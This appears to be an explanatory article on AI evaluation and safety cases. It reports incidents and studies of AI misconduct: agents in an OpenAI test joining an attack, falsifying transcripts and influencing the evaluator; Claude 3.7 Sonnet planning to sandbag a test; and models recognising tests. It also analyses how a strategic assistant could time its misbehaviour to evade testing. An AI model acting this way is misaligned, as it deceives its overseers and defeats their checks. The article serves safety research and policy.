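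Only a small share of OpenAI's agents took part, but the others would not necessarily have refused, because an agent that never found the message board had no chance to join. More than half of the agents that used the board joined the attack. Some of them had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent declined and called the activity malicious, according to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted on the forum LessWrong.

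Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, though she stresses that this is her personal view. A reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. The finding about motive fits the reader's explanation, but Cotra could still be right about the danger. The incident is strong evidence that agents will sometimes do serious harm in pursuit of a score, but not that they have a hostile aim that would persist after the test.

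The agents also damaged the evidence that testers depend on. METR found that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and testers usually read transcripts to check whether a score was earned honestly. With only those transcripts and the final scores, a tester might struggle to tell the innocent explanation from the sinister one.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent only six days on the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact confidential information, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. A LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport-accident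 investigators have.

Testers could turn the benchmark's mistake into a useful check by deliberately including a few impossible tasks. An agent can pass these only by cheating, so a pass would reveal cheating that wouldn't show up in an ordinary score. After July 2026, nobody should try this with persistent agents in an environment they might be able to leave.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

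The agents in ExploitGym acted on beliefs about how OpenAI would score them. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results in either direction, because the model might behave well to look good to the tester, or behave badly because it recognises that the simulation isn't real.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell the difference. They collected 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need or wanted to see how the model would respond. The transcript's score, $s$, was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues then calculated

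$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\text{test}}>s_{\text{real}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{test}}=s_{\text{real}}),$$

the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that never confused the two would get 1.

The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best, so models released since can probably do better.

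These figures describe what a model can do when asked directly, and it may notice less when nobody asks. They could also be too low, because the team could not check whether the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. All the models also tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the test partly measures writing style.

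A model that could tell tests from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.89 would not be able to cheat a large test reliably. That score corresponds roughly to recognising 80% of test conversations while mistaking 20% of real ones for tests. If the model misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test, it would misbehave in about 200 of every 1,000 test conversations, and the testers could catch it in any of them.

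The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to make it less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

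*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high AUROC is therefore a reason to look for changes in behaviour, but does not show that there are any.

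A model may also recognise a test without saying so. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which found very few remarks about testing in its experiments, treats that rate as a lower bound on how often models recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of every model it studied distinguished tests from real use. It also describes an outside evaluator that refused to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results. That seems better than publishing a favourable result with a caveat.

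A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to give some wrong ones to stay below 50%. Its score ended up accurate only because it then suspected that the test's real purpose was to see whether it would do this, and submitted the correct answers.

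### A clean result from a system that plans

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to examine what a clean result would prove about a strategic system. In it, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never deliberately writes insecure code. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it wants to write insecure code for customers.

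If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time whatever the circumstances, its chance of passing is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. A clean result is then excellent evidence. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate, $p$, with the tests in mind. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use and gains nothing unless it gets insecure code past the company to customers. It will choose the $p$ that maximises

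$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p,$$

its chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it expects to write afterwards. The best choice is $p=1/1001$. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it will write about ten insecure programs.

The table compares this with cases where the assistant can tell a test from real use. In the last row, it never recognises a test, but one in 100 real uses contains something that could not appear in a test.

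| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance of passing | Chance it is misaligned, after a pass | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |
| Waits for an unmistakable sign of real use | 100% | 50% | 100 |

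If the assistant can't recognise tests, running more of them will make it write insecure code less often, but won't make the company more likely to catch it. With 10,000 tests, the assistant's best rate of writing insecure code falls to about one program in 10,000. It still has a 37% chance of passing, but it will then write only about one insecure program instead of ten. The result is more encouraging if the assistant likes being in use. If it gains even a thousandth as much from writing a secure program for a customer as from writing an insecure one, its best choice in the original 1,000-test case is never to write insecure code.

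Running more tests doesn't help catch an assistant that waits for an unmistakable sign of real use. In this model, if the tests contain no such signs, waiting is the assistant's best strategy when more than about one real use in 1,000 contains one. With 10,000 tests, the threshold drops to one in 10,000, so adding tests makes waiting more attractive. The company is better off if the tests have the unmistakable signs that give them away, and real use has none. An assistant that sees no sign will then infer that it is probably in real use, and some tests will catch it because they happen to contain no sign.

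All of this assumes that the company can recognise insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a strategic system could choose harm that looks like an honest mistake, which no number of tests would expose. They also warn against reading their figures as predictions. Nobody has shown that any current model chooses a rate of misbehaviour in this way, and a real company could keep checking code after release and withdraw the assistant if it found a problem.

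A company can try to make its tests more realistic, or restrict what reaches the assistant in real use to material that could also appear in a test. Li and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of how recognisable each benchmark is alongside the scores, which would warn readers about tests that every model can spot. But an average over hundreds of transcripts could look reassuring even if one real conversation in 500 contained an unmistakable sign that it was not a test, which would be enough for an assistant waiting for such a sign.

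## How does a safety case use evidence that testing alone cannot supply?

A safety case combines test results with evidence about the world outside the test, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how quickly the developer would respond. The coding assistant that writes insecure code only after an unmistakable sign of real use would pass every test. A company that wants to call it safe therefore needs another reason to think it will never see such a sign, or that staff would catch the insecure code before it did much harm.

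*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The person writing a safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into smaller ones. They must support each smaller claim with evidence or openly list it as an assumption. A reviewer then looks for an objection that would defeat one of the claims, because the top claim may then fail too.

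Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Operators now have to explain why their own platform is safe, which a list of general rules can't do. The UK Ministry of Defence also uses safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes its standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case".

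AI developers can argue that a model is incapable of causing some harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) focuses on incapability, which capability tests can support directly. Once a model is capable of causing the harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

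### A safety case for a chatbot

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The assumed attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who has to work for more than two weeks to have any chance of success. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters prompts and replies, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

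The example follows five steps proposed in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and argues that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The top claim is that the assistant does not increase expected harm by more than a threshold, $T$. The table lists some of the claims that support it, each with an objection that would defeat it.

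| Claim | Evidence in the example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | A second route, such as helping a trained chemist |
| The test requests represent what an attacker would ask | Experts' judgement | A necessary step that nobody put on the list |
| Red-teamers are more capable than novices and try hard | Hiring records, bonuses and equal resources | Novices getting a jailbreak the red team didn't find |
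| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that it has neither the motive nor the ability to fake good behaviour | Signs that it recognises tests and changes its behaviour |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | A written policy | An attack that takes only a few days |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same policy, and the view that no outsider could remove them | Someone stealing the model and running it without filters |

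A red-team test provides direct evidence for only part of this table. Even a perfect result could not show, for example, that the developer will keep its promise to act within a month.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Red-teamers work through a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have fulfilled after each hour of effort. A grader compares every answer with what the assistant would give without safeguards, as in Anthropic's bounty. The red-teamers may start with whichever requests look easiest, while a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. This makes the safeguards look slightly weaker than they are, and a safety case should err in that direction.

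A red team that keeps losing its accounts to bans spends less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues let the testers keep their accounts, but tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods, such as using stolen documents, that the team cannot try.

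Daily retraining causes a similar difficulty. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list in an afternoon, before any retraining. In the example, a real novice could use only about three answers a day, so the jailbreak might stop working after the first few. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by retraining after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

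### From hours of effort to expected harm

The developer now has to work out whether the extra effort would deter enough attackers. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the average harm done by a success, and $f(t)$ the distribution of how long attackers persist. Let $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ be an attacker's chance of success after working for time $t$ without the assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with the safeguarded assistant. The harm that the assistant adds each year is

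$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\bigl[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\bigr]f(t)\,dt.$$

The red-team results enter through $p_{\text{post}}$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ days in all, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. In other words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer over it.

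An example shows how the parts combine. All its numbers are invented except the three requests a day. Suppose the red team needs one working day to get each answer past the safeguards, so three answers take three extra days. Replacing banned accounts takes another two days. A novice then needs six days to make the progress that would take one day with an unguarded assistant.

Suppose also that 100 people a year attempt an attack and persist for two months on average, for a total of 200 months of effort. Each month adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of success without an assistant and 0.6 points with an unguarded one. The safeguards cut the 0.6 points by a factor of six, to 0.1. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 a year with no assistant, 1.2 with an unguarded assistant and 0.2 with the safeguarded one. If a success kills 100 people on average, the safeguarded assistant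 adds ten expected deaths a year and the unguarded one would add 110. A developer with a threshold of 25 would release the safeguarded version.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Successes a year with the assistant | Expected deaths it adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 10 |
| Getting past the safeguards takes half as long | 0.27 | 17 |
| Replacing a banned account takes no time | 0.30 | 20 |
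| Twice as many people attempt an attack | 0.40 | 20 |
| The unguarded assistant is twice as helpful | 0.40 | 30 |
| A published jailbreak removes the time spent on evasion | 0.40 | 30 |
| The published jailbreak also avoids bans | 1.20 | 110 |

Clymer and colleagues do not rank their inputs, but in this example the conclusion is most sensitive to the time that safeguards add, because a single published jailbreak could reduce it to zero and multiply the added harm by eleven. Doubling the number of attackers only doubles the added harm, while doubling the unguarded assistant's helpfulness triples it, because the risk without any assistant stays the same. The sensitivity to helpfulness is worrying if a model can deliberately underperform on capability tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered doing, because the developer would then underestimate how helpful the unguarded assistant is.

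The example also assumes that every month of work adds equally to the chance of success. If an attack instead required six months of work with an unguarded assistant, the safeguards would extend this to three years. The estimate would depend almost entirely on how many people would persist for three years, which no red team can measure.

### How precise is the estimate?

Critics of safety cases complain about false precision, and the estimate of ten deaths a year is a good example. If the experts' figures for the number of attempts and the deaths per success could each be off by a factor of three, the true number could be anywhere from about one to 90 deaths a year.

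The space shuttle shows how wrong such estimates can be. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

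Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right if the developer uses the model to find out which mistakes would reverse its decision. In the example, the risk would stay below the developer's threshold if its estimate of the number of attackers were wrong by a factor of two, but the same error about how helpful the unguarded assistant is could push the risk above it. The developer should therefore spend more on capability tests than on refining its estimate of the number of attackers.

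### After release

A universal jailbreak may appear after release, when far more people are looking for one, so the red team in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keeps working after the assistant is released. They may search social media for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated harm is heading towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant.

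To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices needed time to turn the answers into an attack. The developer would have about two months to spare. The month is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the simulation's inputs, but another developer could repeat the calculation with its own figures.

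Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, and leave those for future work. Hacking may often be such a harm. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in little more than five hours. If a jailbreak gave criminals the same help, a developer that took a month to respond would be far too slow. The developer would need safeguards that respond within minutes, or would have to restrict who can use the model.

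### Reviewers who try to break the argument

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. For example, in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

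The disaster shows that a long safety case can hide an assumption nobody has tested, though one example does not show how often this happens. The obvious remedy is to give someone the job of defeating the argument. Clymer and colleagues do this for the red team, whose contractors earn a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, own no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they perform much worse than their colleagues. But the rest of the argument rests largely on "expert assessment", and they propose no similar reward for an expert who finds a missing request or a second route to harm.

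A reviewer also needs assumptions that observable evidence could disprove. "The red team is highly skilled" is hard to test, but a bounty claim could disprove the assumption that "no novice with less than $30,000 will get more than ten useful answers in a month." The developer would then know that it had to withdraw the safety case until it had fixed the problem.

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become better at telling tests from real use, so a reviewer should now ask for new evidence. The paper also argued that even a model with bad aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices commit mass murder, and this reason remains more convincing.

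### When suspicion has no natural end

A critic can respond to any safety case by saying that a clever enough attacker would still get through. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why nobody can prove this critic wrong. One successful attack disproves the claim that a system's defences are sufficient, but no observation can disprove the claim that the system is insecure or needs one more defence, because a future attack could always succeed.

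As a result, Herley argues, security advice only grows, because every new attack is a reason to add a precaution but no event is a reason to drop one. Someone with 100 accounts who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. AI developers could repeat this pattern if they added a filter after every jailbreak and never removed any, and each filter may block some honest users' requests.

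Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a defence should make an observable difference. He rejects "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition, because a critic can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. A critic who predicts that five experts will find a universal jailbreak within a combined 1,000 hours, however, could be proved wrong.

The glossary of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines outside attackers who do not work for a government as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to their target. The definition concerns break-ins at the developer, such as the theft of a model, but safety cases for jailbreaks could use similar limits.

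A developer could also use red-team tests to decide when to remove a filter. The developer would measure how long an attack takes with and without it, and consider removing it if the time hardly changed. Herley warns that backup measures can look useless in such comparisons, since passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks. Testers could allow for this by switching off the other safeguards first.

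Such limits leave some uncertainty. A safety case for attackers with €1 million does not cover what a government could do. If the author assumes that attackers are stronger than they are, no observation will correct the mistake, and several cautious assumptions can combine into a large overestimate. If each of the six main assumptions in the calculation of added harm doubled the estimated risk, and the effects multiplied, the final figure would be 64 times too high. Clymer and colleagues recognise that an overcautious evaluation could be "crying wolf".

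*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims like scientific theories, which people revise when they find a counterexample. On this view, a developer should respond to a successful attack by narrowing the claim or improving the safeguard, and should also check any other claim that relied on the same assumption.

### What regulators ask for

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this and related duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The rules have applied since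 August 2025, and enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code asks for something close to a safety case. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The justification must include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards, and it must describe the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relied on jailbreaks taking weeks to find would have to list a quickly found jailbreak as one of those conditions.

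The Code sets firmer requirements for how robust safeguards must be than for how developers test them. Safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The Code lists red teaming only as an example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks. But an appendix summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) requires testers to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A developer worried about skilled attackers could hardly meet that standard with a fixed list of old prompts.

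The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that qualified independent evaluators must also assess each model, with access that may include its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code counts evaluators as independent only if they are financially independent of the developer and do not answer to its managers, so the contractors in Clymer and colleagues' example would probably not qualify.

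The Code also covers the period after release. Developers must monitor their models, and the Code suggests bug bounties as one way to do this. They must also give some independent evaluators free access. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are a clear improvement on the secrecy agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks.

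Each developer still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a company could follow every step and reach a favourable conclusion because it set a generous threshold. The AI Office receives the reasoning, so it can at least challenge the threshold, which it could not do with test scores alone.

Elsewhere, formal safety cases remain mostly voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore documents inspired by them. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI set out its support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later that month, it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

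eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing.

A safety case for a training run would need different claims from the chatbot example, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in one of OpenAI's own tests. The developer would have to argue that its agents can't reach outside computers, that staff would notice if they did, and that someone could stop the run in time. Red-teamers could try to break the isolation, and engineers could support part of the argument through design choices, such as not connecting the training computers to the internet. But a company with an expensive run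 on hold has a strong reason to accept its own argument, so a rule requiring a safety case would achieve much more if someone outside the company could reject it.
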